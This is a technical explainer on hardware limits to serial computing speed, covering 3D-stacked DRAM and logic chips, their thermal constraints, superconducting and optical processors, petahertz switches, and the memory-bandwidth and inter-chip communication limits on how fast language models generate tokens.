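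None of these methods makes a transistor switch faster, and shorter wires could at most roughly double the speed of a typical path between gates. Folding an existing flat design into layers without redesigning it improves the product of its energy use and delay by a factor of only about 1.4.

Stacking does little to reduce the delay of a single memory access. Ten millimetres of interposer wire adds about 0.9 nanoseconds, whereas reading a row of DRAM takes tens of nanoseconds wherever the memory is. Stacking's main benefit is higher bandwidth, which shortens the serial steps of a language model because the model has to read its parameters from memory for every token.

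### The Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and SkyWater chip

In December 2025, engineers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a monolithic chip that they had built with the American chipmaker SkyWater. The chip has carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which stores a bit as a high or low electrical resistance, above a layer of ordinary silicon transistors. It was the first chip from a commercial factory to combine memory and logic in this way, according to the abstract of their conference talk, Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025). SkyWater kept the process for the upper layers at or below 415 °C.

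According to the abstract, the layered chip reads four times as much data and does four times as much computing per second as a flat chip of the same area that uses silicon transistors and the same kind of memory. The two chips have the same latency.

Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) reports that early hardware tests showed the fourfold gain. It also reports that simulations of taller versions, which nobody has built, showed gains of up to twelvefold on AI tasks, including some derived from Meta's LLaMA language models.

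The university also describes a path to improvements of 100 to 1,000 times in energy-delay product, which is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. These figures combine energy savings and speed, so they do not show how much faster a chip would run. A chip could reach the upper figure by using 1,000 times less energy at the same speed, or by running 32 times faster and using 32 times less energy. The university hopes for these improvements but has not yet achieved them.

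SkyWater used 90- and 130-nanometre manufacturing processes that are more than 20 years old. The fourfold gain is over a flat chip of similar age, so it doesn't mean that the prototype is faster than a current AI chip. The project did show that a commercial factory can make such layers, and the team produced a design kit so that other engineers can use the process.

### Raptor

d-Matrix plans to launch a chip called Raptor in 2027. It is meant for running language models, not training them. Its logic die, made by TSMC, sits face to face on a DRAM die, with microbumps 36 micrometres apart. Each card has 32 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) article on the chip. The company puts the practical ceiling for a processor with HBM4 at about 20 terabytes per second.

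Moving one bit between the dies takes 0.37 picojoules. At full bandwidth, the power of the interface is therefore

$$100 \times 10^{12}\ \tfrac{\text{bytes}}{\text{s}} \times 8\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{byte}} \times 0.37 \times 10^{-12}\ \tfrac{\text{J}}{\text{bit}} = 296\ \text{watts}$$

which matches d-Matrix's own figure. The whole package has a budget of 422 watts, so moving data uses about 70% of it. At HBM's 2.4 picojoules per bit, the same bandwidth would take 1,920 watts. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that d-Matrix saves a further 20% of the interface power by inverting a block of data whenever that means fewer lines have to change.

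Raptor gets its bandwidth from a huge number of slow connections. The memory consists of small banks, each with its own 256-bit link to the logic above. The published sizes imply that a card needs about eight DRAM dies with 768 working banks each, which gives nearly 200,000 data lines per die. To reach 100 terabytes per second, each line has to carry only about 500 million bits per second, a sixteenth of the speed of an HBM4 line. This fits d-Matrix's *Going Vertical* (2026), which reports that the signals run at the natural speed of DRAM, a few hundred megahertz.

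The energy figure is the best supported of these numbers. d-Matrix measured about 0.35 picojoules per bit on a test chip called Pavehawk, and around 0.4 in the worst conditions. The speed at which Raptor will produce text is still a projection:

| Model | Conditions | Projected tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | Context of a million tokens | 988 |
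| Kimi K3 | 32 users at once | 785 |
| GLM 5.2 | 32 users at once | 2,121 |

The first figure comes from Tom's Hardware and the other two from HotHardware, which noted that d-Matrix did not seem to have given a live demonstration. A rate of 988 tokens per second would be 120 to 250 times the pace of human language. A 2026 ISCA paper by d-Matrix and the University of British Columbia projects about 4.7 times the throughput per card of designs with HBM. This projection is close to the fivefold difference in bandwidth, but it comes from simulations based on early silicon. *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 19 November 2026) still described Raptor as due in 2027.

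Memory speed is probably not the main limit on the projected rate of 988 tokens per second. Kimi K3 needs a rack of 72 cards, which have 2.3 terabytes of memory between them. If all the cards read at once, they could read their entire contents in 0.32 milliseconds, but each token takes 1.01 milliseconds at the projected rate. Communication between cards probably takes up much of the remaining time. Aayush Ankit, who led the design of the chip, said at the presentation that communication soon becomes the bottleneck when each unit of computing is so fast.

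### Cerebras's stacked wafer

Cerebras gets very high bandwidth without stacking by keeping a model in SRAM, memory built from transistors on the processor itself. But an SRAM cell is about ten times the size of a DRAM cell, and one of the company's wafers holds only 44 gigabytes. The new CS-4 rack has three wafers, with 132 gigabytes of SRAM in total, according to the Tom's Hardware article on Cerebras, *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM.

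Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in its CS-6 system. The CS-5, due in 2027, comes first, so a stacked wafer is unlikely before 2028. A single layer of DRAM covering the present wafer would add about 0.5 terabytes at Raptor's storage density, or 1 to 1.2 terabytes at HBM4's. That would be 12 to 28 times the current capacity, although Cerebras expects stacking to let it make the processor smaller.

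Extra capacity can make a model faster by reducing the number of wafers it needs. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, or 32 of today's wafers. Each transfer between wafers takes 2 microseconds, so transfers would add 62 microseconds per token. With an extra terabyte on each wafer, the model would fit on two, and the transfer time would fall to 2 microseconds. Saving 60 microseconds is useful at the 5,000 tokens per second that Cerebras projects for large models on the CS-5, where each token takes 200 microseconds. That projection is for a flat wafer and is about five times d-Matrix's projection for Raptor.

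### Cooling a stack

When heat flows through a layer of material, one side becomes hotter than the other by

$$\Delta T = \frac{q\,d}{k}$$

where q is the heat flow per unit area, d is the thickness of the layer and k is its thermal conductivity. For a microbump bond, Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, use a thickness of 13 micrometres and a conductivity of 3.6 watts per metre per degree. At 0.5 watts per square millimetre, one such bond adds 1.8 °C. If all the heat had to pass through 12 of them, they would add 22 °C. The same thickness of solid silicon would add about 40 times less.

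A better heatsink can't remove these internal steps. Subhasish Mitra, who led the SkyWater project, has argued in Stanford University slides that today's cooling is inadequate for dense stacks, even with advanced heatsinks. He cites a copper heatsink, cooled by boiling liquid, that would add only half a degree at 0.5 watts per square millimetre. A single bond would add more than three times as much.

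Heat is a bigger problem for DRAM than for logic. DRAM's capacitors leak charge, so the memory has to read and rewrite every row before the data is lost, and heat speeds up the leak. In Raptor's memory, a bit lasts 32 milliseconds at 85 °C but only 4 milliseconds at 105 °C, the temperature the chip is designed for, so the memory has to refresh its data eight times as often.

Raptor's small memory banks reduce the bandwidth needed for refreshing. Each bank has 1,366 rows, and refreshing them uses 1.37% of the memory's bandwidth, which implies about 40 nanoseconds per row. ServeTheHome reports that banks usually have 16 to 32 times as many rows. Refreshing banks of that size at 105 °C would use 22 to 44% of the bandwidth. Errors are also more common in hot memory, so Raptor needs extra error correction.

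The processor generally produces most of the heat in such a stack, as *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) explains, so it matters a great deal which die is on top. Raptor has its logic on top, directly under a liquid-cooled plate, so the processor's heat doesn't have to pass through the memory, but power and outside signals have to come up through the DRAM. d-Matrix says the DRAM can stay below 100 °C in this arrangement if the stack releases no more than 0.5 watts per square millimetre. Ordinary chip cooling can remove twice that much, so the limit is set by the memory's tolerance for heat.

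Putting the memory on top is much harder. Imec, a semiconductor research institute in Belgium, simulated a GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI systems, with four stacks of 12 DRAM dies each on top of it and the cooling above them. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the simulated GPU reached 141.7 °C while running a realistic AI training task, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory was beside it and the cooling was the same.

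Imec brought the stacked version down to 70.8 °C by merging memory stacks, improving the silicon that conducts heat around them, cooling the package from both sides and lowering the GPU's clock rate. Halving the clock rate cut the peak temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C, which was the target for the memory, but it slowed training by 28%. The stacked package still did more work per unit of area than the side-by-side one. That may be a good tradeoff for a training run spread over thousands of chips, but it is a poor one for a long chain of dependent steps.

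### How far this is from a computing cube

The cube in the earlier example has 10,000 layers in one millimetre. HBM4 fits at most 16 dies into about three quarters of a millimetre, and all of them store or move data. Raptor has one layer of memory and one of logic. When an Nvidia employee asked about adding more, d-Matrix co-founder Sudeep Bhoja replied that getting a single layer of memory to work was hard enough. Samsung has presented a concept for putting HBM directly on a processor, but has no production date for it.

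In 2026, Chen and colleagues, also at imec, simulated the design closest to a cube. DRAM dies stand on edge on top of a GPU, like books on a shelf, with slabs of silicon, copper or diamond between them to carry heat upwards. Because every die touches the GPU, bandwidth grows with the number of dies. Korean and Japanese researchers have proposed similar arrangements, which Uko (2026), in *Researchers turn HBM on its side to tackle AI memory's heat wall*, describes as unproven.

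| Arrangement | Height | Capacity | Bandwidth | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-stacked memory on the GPU | – | 202 GB | – | 121.7 °C |
| Upright dies, silicon slabs | 3 mm | 202 GB | 58.8 TB/s | 103.4 °C |
| Upright dies, copper slabs | 5 mm | 337 GB | 58.8 TB/s | 100.2 °C |
| Twice as many dies per copper slab | 5 mm | 506 GB | 88.2 TB/s | 112.7 °C |
| Densest packing, copper slabs | 5 mm | 674 GB | 117.6 TB/s | 118.7 °C |

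Taller and denser blocks ran hotter. In simulated training of a 32-billion-parameter model, they were also barely faster than the 3-millimetre version, because the GPU's arithmetic had become the bottleneck. Generating text one token at a time depends more on bandwidth, so it might benefit more from the denser versions.

Even this block stacks only its memory, and its logic is still a single layer. Signals between distant parts of the processor still cross that layer, which takes 4.7 nanoseconds on a die 30 millimetres wide. Dividing the same logic among 16 layers would make the die 7.5 millimetres wide and cut the crossing time to about 1.2 nanoseconds. But if the heat still left through the top, each square millimetre of the top surface would have to carry 16 times as much. Under Raptor's limit of 0.5 watts per square millimetre, each layer could release only about 0.03 watts per square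 millimetre.

Shorter wires would save some energy, but the transistors would still release heat every time they switched. A cube of logic circuits would therefore need coolant flowing through its interior, or switches that use far less energy than today's transistors.

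## Superconducting, optical and other fast switches

Several kinds of device switch much faster than a silicon transistor does inside a working processor, but none has yet led to a general-purpose computer that finishes serial tasks sooner than silicon computers do.

Gates account for only part of a computer's running time. Suppose a silicon machine has a processor cycle of 500 picoseconds, half of it spent in gates and half in wires. Reading from main memory takes 50 nanoseconds, of which gates account for an assumed five. The rest is spent on long wires and on waiting for the tiny charge in each memory cell to produce a readable signal. If every gate became 100 times faster and everything else stayed the same, the cycle would shorten to about 250 picoseconds and the memory read to about 45 nanoseconds.

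| | Before | With gates 100 times faster | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 500 ps | 252.5 ps | 1.98 times |
| One memory read | 50 ns | 45.05 ns | 1.11 times |
| A step with one read and ten cycles | 55 ns | 47.6 ns | 1.16 times |

Even if gates accounted for half of the memory read time, much faster gates would make the whole step only about twice as fast. A new substrate therefore has to improve wires and memory as well as switches.

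### Superconducting logic

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Most superconducting chips use niobium and run at about 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. Their switch is the Josephson junction, two pieces of superconductor separated by a very thin barrier. A small current crosses the barrier without any voltage. When the current exceeds a critical value, the junction produces one short voltage pulse and then resets itself. The area under the pulse depends only on Planck's constant h and the charge of the electron e:

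$$\int V\,dt = \frac{h}{2e} \approx 2.07 \times 10^{-15}\ \text{volt-seconds}$$

This amount is called a flux quantum, and circuits that compute with such pulses use single-flux-quantum (SFQ) logic. A pulse between two clock ticks means 1, and no pulse means 0. *Superconducting Digital Electronics* (Yoshikawa, 2025) gives a typical pulse length of about three picoseconds. Pulses travel along superconducting lines with very little loss or spreading, so SFQ circuits also avoid much of the wire delay that slows silicon chips.

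*Rapid single flux quantum T-flip flop operating up to 770 GHz* (Chen, Rylyakov and colleagues, 1999) describes the circuit that holds the speed record for a single circuit, 770 GHz. It sends out one pulse for every two it receives. The average voltage on a line is proportional to its pulse rate, so an output voltage of half the input voltage showed that the circuit was working. It handled a pulse every 1.3 picoseconds, while a silicon gate in a working processor takes about 25 picoseconds, although a bare silicon transistor takes only about one.

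In 2000, HPCwire's *SCIENCE & ENGINEERING NEWS* reported that complex circuits of this kind could run at more than 100 GHz. Processors haven't reached that speed. *ERSFQ 8-bit Parallel Arithmetic Logic Unit* (2019) cites an arithmetic unit that ran at 80 GHz in 2015, but an arithmetic unit is only one part of a processor. The fastest complete processor in Yoshikawa's survey is an eight-bit machine from 2023 that has 11,000 junctions and ran at 60 GHz.

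Even the 60 GHz clock rate overstates its serial speed, because the machine processes numbers one bit at a time. If each bit takes one cycle, adding two 64-bit numbers takes 64 cycles, or 1.07 nanoseconds. A 3 GHz silicon processor does the same addition in one 0.33-nanosecond cycle.

Handling all the bits in parallel would help, but most SFQ gates would still have to wait for a clock pulse before producing an output. An SFQ pulse lasts only picoseconds, and designers can't make two pulses reach a gate at exactly the same moment, so the gate stores its inputs until the clock pulse arrives. A chain of 20 gates therefore takes 20 cycles, which at 60 GHz is 333 picoseconds. That is about one cycle of a silicon processor, in which a signal can also pass through about 20 gates because silicon gates respond to steady voltages.

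In *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing*, Michelogiannakis, Butko and colleagues (2025) describe trying to design a standard processor core this way. Directly translating a silicon design would have required a pipeline of a hundred or more stages, compared with fewer than 30 in the most aggressive current silicon processors. They kept the pipeline busy by running many independent threads at once, which raised throughput but did not speed up serial programs. They concluded that an ordinary instruction processor is probably the wrong design for this technology, and they favour circuits that stream data through a fixed arrangement of units. Some newer kinds of superconducting logic don't use clocked gates, but they have their own difficulties with memory.

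### Cold memory and the cost of cooling

The 60 GHz processor has 256 bits of memory. *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) cites a larger superconducting memory chip from 1995 with an access time of 380 picoseconds, about 130 times shorter than the 50-nanosecond read in the example. But that chip held only four kilobits, so storing a language model with 175 billion one-byte parameters would take about 340 million such chips. At 9.5 milliwatts each, they would release more than three megawatts of heat at 4 kelvin.

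The shortage arises because a device storing one flux quantum has to be about 1,000 times larger than one storing a single electron at the same energy, according to Yoshikawa's calculations. Materials in which the current has more inertia could shrink the devices, and engineers are also working on stacked circuits.

Another option is to connect superconducting logic to ordinary transistor memory. Researchers have read out such a hybrid at 38.4 billion bits per second per channel. A speed of 1,000 tokens per second would require reading the whole 175-billion-parameter model once per millisecond, which would take about 36,000 of those channels.

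If superconducting logic made the gates and wires in the example 100 times faster but left the other 45 nanoseconds of each memory read unchanged, the step would take 45.1 nanoseconds instead of 55, a speedup of 1.22.

Superconducting logic is often promoted for its low energy use, but the comparison has to include refrigeration. A pulse releases about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, compared with Yoshikawa's figure of 10⁻¹⁶ joules for switching in a transistor circuit. Moving heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature takes, for each joule, at least

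$$\frac{300 - 4.2}{4.2} \approx 70\ \text{joules}$$

of work, and real refrigerators need several times more. At a fifth of the ideal efficiency, the cost is about 350 joules per joule, and each pulse effectively uses 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a third of the figure for transistors.

That saving disappears in the original form of SFQ logic, where the resistors that supply current to the junctions release about 20 times as much heat as the switching. Including refrigeration, the total is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or seven times the transistor figure. A newer version replaces the resistors with additional junctions and coils. Its supply circuits release only about as much heat as the switching, so the total falls to 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The remaining advantage over transistors is small and depends on how efficient the refrigerator is.

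Another family of superconducting circuits saves more energy by switching gradually. A four-bit processor of this type, called MANA, runs at 5 GHz and takes 27 cycles, or 5.4 nanoseconds, for each operation. A 3 GHz silicon processor completes 16 cycles in that time.

Superconducting circuits may be better suited to imitating neurons, which also communicate in pulses. Yoshikawa gives a delay of about 10 picoseconds for an artificial neuron made of Josephson junctions and 1 to 10 milliseconds for a biological one, a ratio of 100 million to a billion. This again compares single devices. At 100 million times the brain's speed, signal delay would limit a whole brain to 7.5 centimetres across, even if signals travelled at the speed of light. Current manufacturing processes produce circuits with around 10,000 junctions, while a human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

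### Why light multiplies well and switches poorly

Light is very good at carrying signals because beams can cross without affecting each other, so many beams of different colours can share one channel. Light also doesn't have to charge a wire as it travels. In the optical chip that *LightIN* describes, light moves at a quarter of its speed in a vacuum, or 13 picoseconds per millimetre. That is about 12 times faster than a signal in an on-chip wire with repeaters.

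Light makes a poor switch because one signal in a logic gate has to control another, and a beam of light barely affects a second beam unless both pass through a special material, usually at high intensity. Most optical computers therefore use electronics for logic and memory, and use light for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a neural network's arithmetic.

An optical chip can multiply two numbers by setting the brightness of a beam to the first and passing the beam through a filter whose transparency represents the second. If the brightness is 0.5 and the filter lets through 40%, the result is 0.2. A detector that receives several beams adds up their brightness. A grid of filters can therefore multiply a list of inputs by a matrix in the time light takes to cross the grid. Other designs get the same result by splitting and recombining beams so that their waves reinforce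 or cancel one another.

### Optical AI processors

In 2025, *Nature* published papers on two large optical processors. The American company Lightmatter built one, and its page *Building What Comes Next* gives the time for one multiplication. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, which has more than 16,000 optical components. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller processor but reports its errors in unusual detail. MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* (2024) describes a chip that also performs the steps between multiplications, which most designs leave to separate electronics. Converge Digest gives that chip's speed and accuracy.

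| Processor | Matrix size | Reported latency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 128 × 128, four copies | 0.2 ns per multiplication | Close to electronic chips on image and language tasks |
| Hua and colleagues | 64 × 64 | 3 ns per cycle | Tested on optimisation problems |
| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 | 1 ns per multiplication, at the planned rate | 98.1% on handwritten digits, 72.0% on small photographs |
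| *LightIN* | – | Under 0.26 ns, calculated | 93.3% on a set of 150 flowers |
| MIT | – | Under 0.5 ns | Over 92% |

The tests were mostly small. The most demanding was Lightmatter's, which ran the language model BERT and a small text generator trained on Shakespeare. Physics World reports that Lightmatter's chip performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. If each multiplication and its addition count as two operations, each of the four grids starts a new multiplication only every two nanoseconds, ten times the latency in the table. If they count as one operation, the interval is one nanosecond. The electronics can't supply new data as fast as light crosses the grid.

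Accuracy is hard to achieve with light because a beam can have any brightness, so small errors aren't corrected as they are in digital circuits, where every signal counts as either 0 or 1. In the fastest mode of Meyer and colleagues' processor, the average error of a multiplication was 19.4%. Averaging four measurements cut the error to 10.9% but made each result take longer. The processor's accuracy on handwritten digits was 91% in the fast mode and 98.1% with averaging.

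### Converting between light and electricity

Data normally starts and ends in electronic memory. Before each multiplication, converters turn digital numbers into voltages that control the light. Afterwards, detectors turn the light into current, and more converters turn the current into digital numbers.

These electronics use most of the energy in Meyer and colleagues' prototype. The researchers project that the system would perform 0.022 trillion operations per joule, compared with 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H200 chip under favourable conditions. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) gives figures of about 0.82 trillion for Lightmatter's processor and 2.38 trillion for Hua and colleagues' processor.

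Larger grids do more multiplications per conversion. A 9 × 3 grid does 27 multiplications with nine inputs and three outputs, or about two per conversion. A 128 × 128 grid does 16,384 with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, or 64 per conversion. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports an analysis in which optical hardware saves energy mainly with large models and large batches. Large batches slow the output for each user, as they do on electronic chips.

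Loading the matrix also takes time. Meyer and colleagues' processor takes 62 milliseconds to change its 27 weights. To produce a single token, a large language model with 175 billion weights must use all of them once, which would take one such chip almost 13 years. Meyer and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the control electronics, and a better design could be far quicker. But Lightmatter's four grids hold only 65,536 weights at a time, so a large model would still have to stream its weights from memory.

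In the running example, if one optical multiplication of 0.2 nanoseconds replaced all ten cycles of calculation, the step would take 50.2 nanoseconds instead of 55. This is a gain of about 10%, not counting conversion time.

Lightmatter now concentrates on using light to connect chips. In *A New Kind of Computer*, the company describes its processor as a look ahead and says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. Its Passage product can carry a total of 114 trillion bits (about 14 terabytes) per second. Links like this could give each processor faster access to data elsewhere in a large machine, which would speed up serial steps that wait for that data.

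### Terahertz transistors and light-driven switches

A silicon transistor already switches at about a terahertz. One that was 100 times faster would switch at about 94 terahertz, nearly 11 times Frank's limit for parts at room temperature. The running example is therefore an optimistic case for conventional transistors.

Light can drive electrons faster still, because its electric field reverses direction hundreds of trillions of times per second. In *Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene*, Sennary, Shah and colleagues (2025) fired laser pulses at a strip of silicon between two sheets of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The current fell from 29 nanoamps to less than 1 nanoamp in 630 attoseconds (an attosecond is 10⁻¹⁸ seconds), which corresponds to 1.6 petahertz, or 1.6 million gigahertz. The device worked in air at room temperature.

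The current detector took milliseconds to respond, so it couldn't follow a single switching event. Sennary and colleagues instead split each laser pulse in two, varied the delay between the halves, and recorded how the average current changed. The laser fired 20,000 times per second, which left 50 microseconds between pulses, about 80 billion times as long as the switching took.

Researchers have also demonstrated logic gates, but these would be hard to connect to one another. The input of the petahertz gate is the delay between two laser pulses, and its output is a tiny electric current. Something would have to turn that current back into precisely timed pulses before a second gate could use it. Distance is another obstacle, because light travels only 190 nanometres in 630 attoseconds and the laser spot in the experiment was about 50 micrometres wide.

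Switches probably can't get much faster than this. In *The speed limit of optoelectronics*, Ossiander, Golyari and colleagues (2022) freed electrons in a lithium fluoride crystal with an ultraviolet pulse and pushed them with a second, visible pulse. When the second pulse was too strong, some electrons jumped to higher energy bands, where they moved the opposite way and cancelled part of the current. The team inferred a limit of about one petahertz for controlling currents in solids with light. Sandberg estimated the same limit, 10¹⁵ transitions per second, from the strength of chemical bonds.

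A working computer would also need memory, compact light sources and a way to read results. Heide, Keathley and Kling (2024), in *Petahertz electronics*, report one experimental graphene logic gate, but light-driven memory existed only in proposals and simulations. They note that small on-chip lasers can produce suitably short pulses about 10 billion times per second. A machine that needed a new pulse for every step would run at about 10 GHz, less than twice the clock rate of the fastest desktop processors.

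Energy would be a further problem. The most efficient devices in Heide and colleagues' review need tens of picojoules per pulse. If a gate used 20 picojoules each time and really did switch 10¹⁵ times per second, it would consume

$$20 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{J} \times 10^{15}\ \text{s}^{-1} = 20{,}000\ \text{watts}$$

which is about 50 times the power of d-Matrix's whole Raptor package.

A switching time of 630 attoseconds is about 1,700 times shorter than a silicon transistor's. If every gate in the example were 1,700 times faster instead of 100 times faster, the processor's cycle would fall from 252.5 picoseconds to 250.1, and the memory read would still take 45 nanoseconds.

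## How fast a language model can produce text

For each token a language model produces, the chips must read billions of parameters from memory. When several chips share the work, they must also exchange partial results hundreds of times. These two delays largely determine how many tokens per second a user receives, so faster gates alone would do little to speed up the model.

### Why tokens come one at a time

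A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The next run, or pass, can't start until the software has picked the token, because that token is part of its input. Engineers call this phase "decoding".

Within each pass, the data also go through the model's layers in order. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, counts four matrix multiplications in a standard layer that must be done one after another. Two belong to attention, which combines information from different places in the text, and two belong to a feed-forward network that processes the result. A model with 80 layers therefore does 320 matrix multiplications in a row for each token, and 320,000 for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

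Reading a prompt is much quicker than generating text, because the chips already have all the prompt's tokens and can process them in one pass. Each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that rate, which Erdil considers realistic for this phase, it could process about 3,600 prompt tokens per second, compared with at most 24 tokens per second when generating text for one user.

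The two phases suit different hardware. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that Nvidia and Cerebras plan to combine their machines, with Nvidia's chips processing the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generating the text.

### The bandwidth ceiling

The limit of 24 tokens per second comes from memory. Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers in its matrices. They don't fit in the small fast memory on an ordinary chip, so the chip has to read them again from its main memory for every token. This sets a ceiling on its speed:

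$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{B}{p\,N}$$

Here B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, N is the number of weights and p is the number of bytes per weight. A 70-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so the ceiling is

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{12}}{140 \times 10^{9}} \approx 24\ \text{tokens per second}$$

or 42 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes only 0.14 milliseconds of that, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

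An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this version of the model wouldn't fit. Operators often store weights with fewer bits, which saves space and reading time but may reduce quality. Faster memory also raises the maximum speed at which a model can produce text. Tom's Hardware reports a bandwidth of up to 15.4 terabytes per second for Jalapeño, OpenAI's own AI chip.

| Bytes per weight | Size of the model | Ceiling on an H100 (tokens per second) | Ceiling on Jalapeño (tokens per second) |
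|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 GB | 24 | 110 |
| 1 | 70 GB | 47 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 35 GB | 94 | 440 |

A model's maximum speed falls as the text gets longer, because it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache and reads the whole cache on each pass. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calculates a cache of 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes after 128,000. The larger cache would cut the H100's maximum speed from 24 tokens per second to 18.

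### Spreading a model over more chips

If eight chips each hold an eighth of the weights, they can all read at once, which raises the ceiling eightfold. By this reasoning, 128 Jalapeño chips could read a trillion-parameter model more than 2,000 times per second, but Tom's Hardware notes that real systems are far slower.

The reason is communication. Each chip works out only part of each matrix multiplication, so the chips have to add up their partial results before any of them can start the next one. Erdil estimates the time per token as

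$$t = 2\,L\,n\,h\,(\sqrt{G} - 1) + \frac{p\,N}{G\,B}$$

where L is the number of layers, n is the number of exchanges per layer (four), h is the time for one hop between chips (one microsecond) and G is the number of chips. The right-hand term is the reading time. The left-hand term is the time for the exchanges, and it contains a square root because engineers cut each matrix both lengthwise and crosswise. In a group of 100 chips, each exchange then involves only ten. If those ten form a ring, the data go round it almost twice, which takes 18 hops.

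For the 70-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight and 80 layers, the formula gives these results on H100 chips:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 19.6 ms | 51 |

Text generation is fastest with 26 chips, regardless of budget. A thousand chips would be slower than eight. Engineers would probably connect a thousand chips in a branching tree instead of a ring, which would reduce the communication delay between chips but not remove it.

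With the best number of chips, the time per token for a large model is roughly

$$t_{\min} \approx 3\,(L\,n\,h)^{2/3} \left(\frac{p\,N}{B}\right)^{1/3}$$

so doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time by only about 21%, while halving the hop time cuts it by 37%. Erdil checked this against chips made by the company Groq, which had about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Groq's service was in fact two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips.

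The formula also shows how speed depends on a model's size. As developers make models bigger, they tend to increase the number of layers roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters. Substituting this for L gives

$$t_{\min} \propto \left(N^{1/4}\right)^{2/3} \times N^{1/3} = N^{1/2}$$

so a model with 100 times as many parameters takes about ten times as long per token. Pope and colleagues measured 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token in 2022 for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on Google's chips. Starting from the smallest, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil cautions that the fit is partly luck, because effects that the formula ignores seem to cancel out. The rule also covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

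The simple formula ignores several delays. In a fuller version, Erdil adds a fixed 6.8 microseconds for each exchange and 4 microseconds for starting each multiplication, and assumes that chips get only 75% of their advertised memory bandwidth. With one byte per weight, the maximum for the 70-billion-parameter model is then 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 chips, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the next generation, the H100. Two generations of better hardware therefore raised the maximum by only 45%.

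One of the assumptions is pessimistic, because chips could fetch the next layer's weights while they wait for an exchange to finish, if there are enough chips to hold a whole layer in their fast memory. Overlapping the reading and the exchanges completely could at most halve the time per token.

### What faster memory would allow

*Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper by Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia's research division, examines how fast decoding could be if engineers removed nearly all avoidable delays. Its model, LIMINAL, assumes that memory never stalls and software adds no delay. Each layer needs three exchanges between chips, which take 0.2 microseconds each in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in larger groups.

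Their main example is Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers. They spread it over 128 chips, each with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, similar to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At one byte per weight, the two delays are

$$\frac{405 \times 10^{9}}{128 \times 4 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.79\ \text{ms} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 126 \times 3 \times 1.5\ \mu\text{s} \approx 0.57\ \text{ms}$$

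which add up to 1.36 milliseconds, or about 740 tokens per second. The study's own results are 743 to 776, depending on the length of the text. With only eight chips, the same model would produce 80 to 86 tokens per second.

Davies and colleagues found that large systems with better memory, such as stacked DRAM or SRAM, could reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, even with 128,000 tokens of earlier text. The upper end of that range would also require faster exchanges, because exchanges of 1.5 microseconds limit the 126-layer model to 1,760 tokens per second, however fast it reads its weights. The limit would be about 3,300 on a wafer-sized chip, where the study assumes each exchange takes 0.8 microseconds. The researchers concluded that 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

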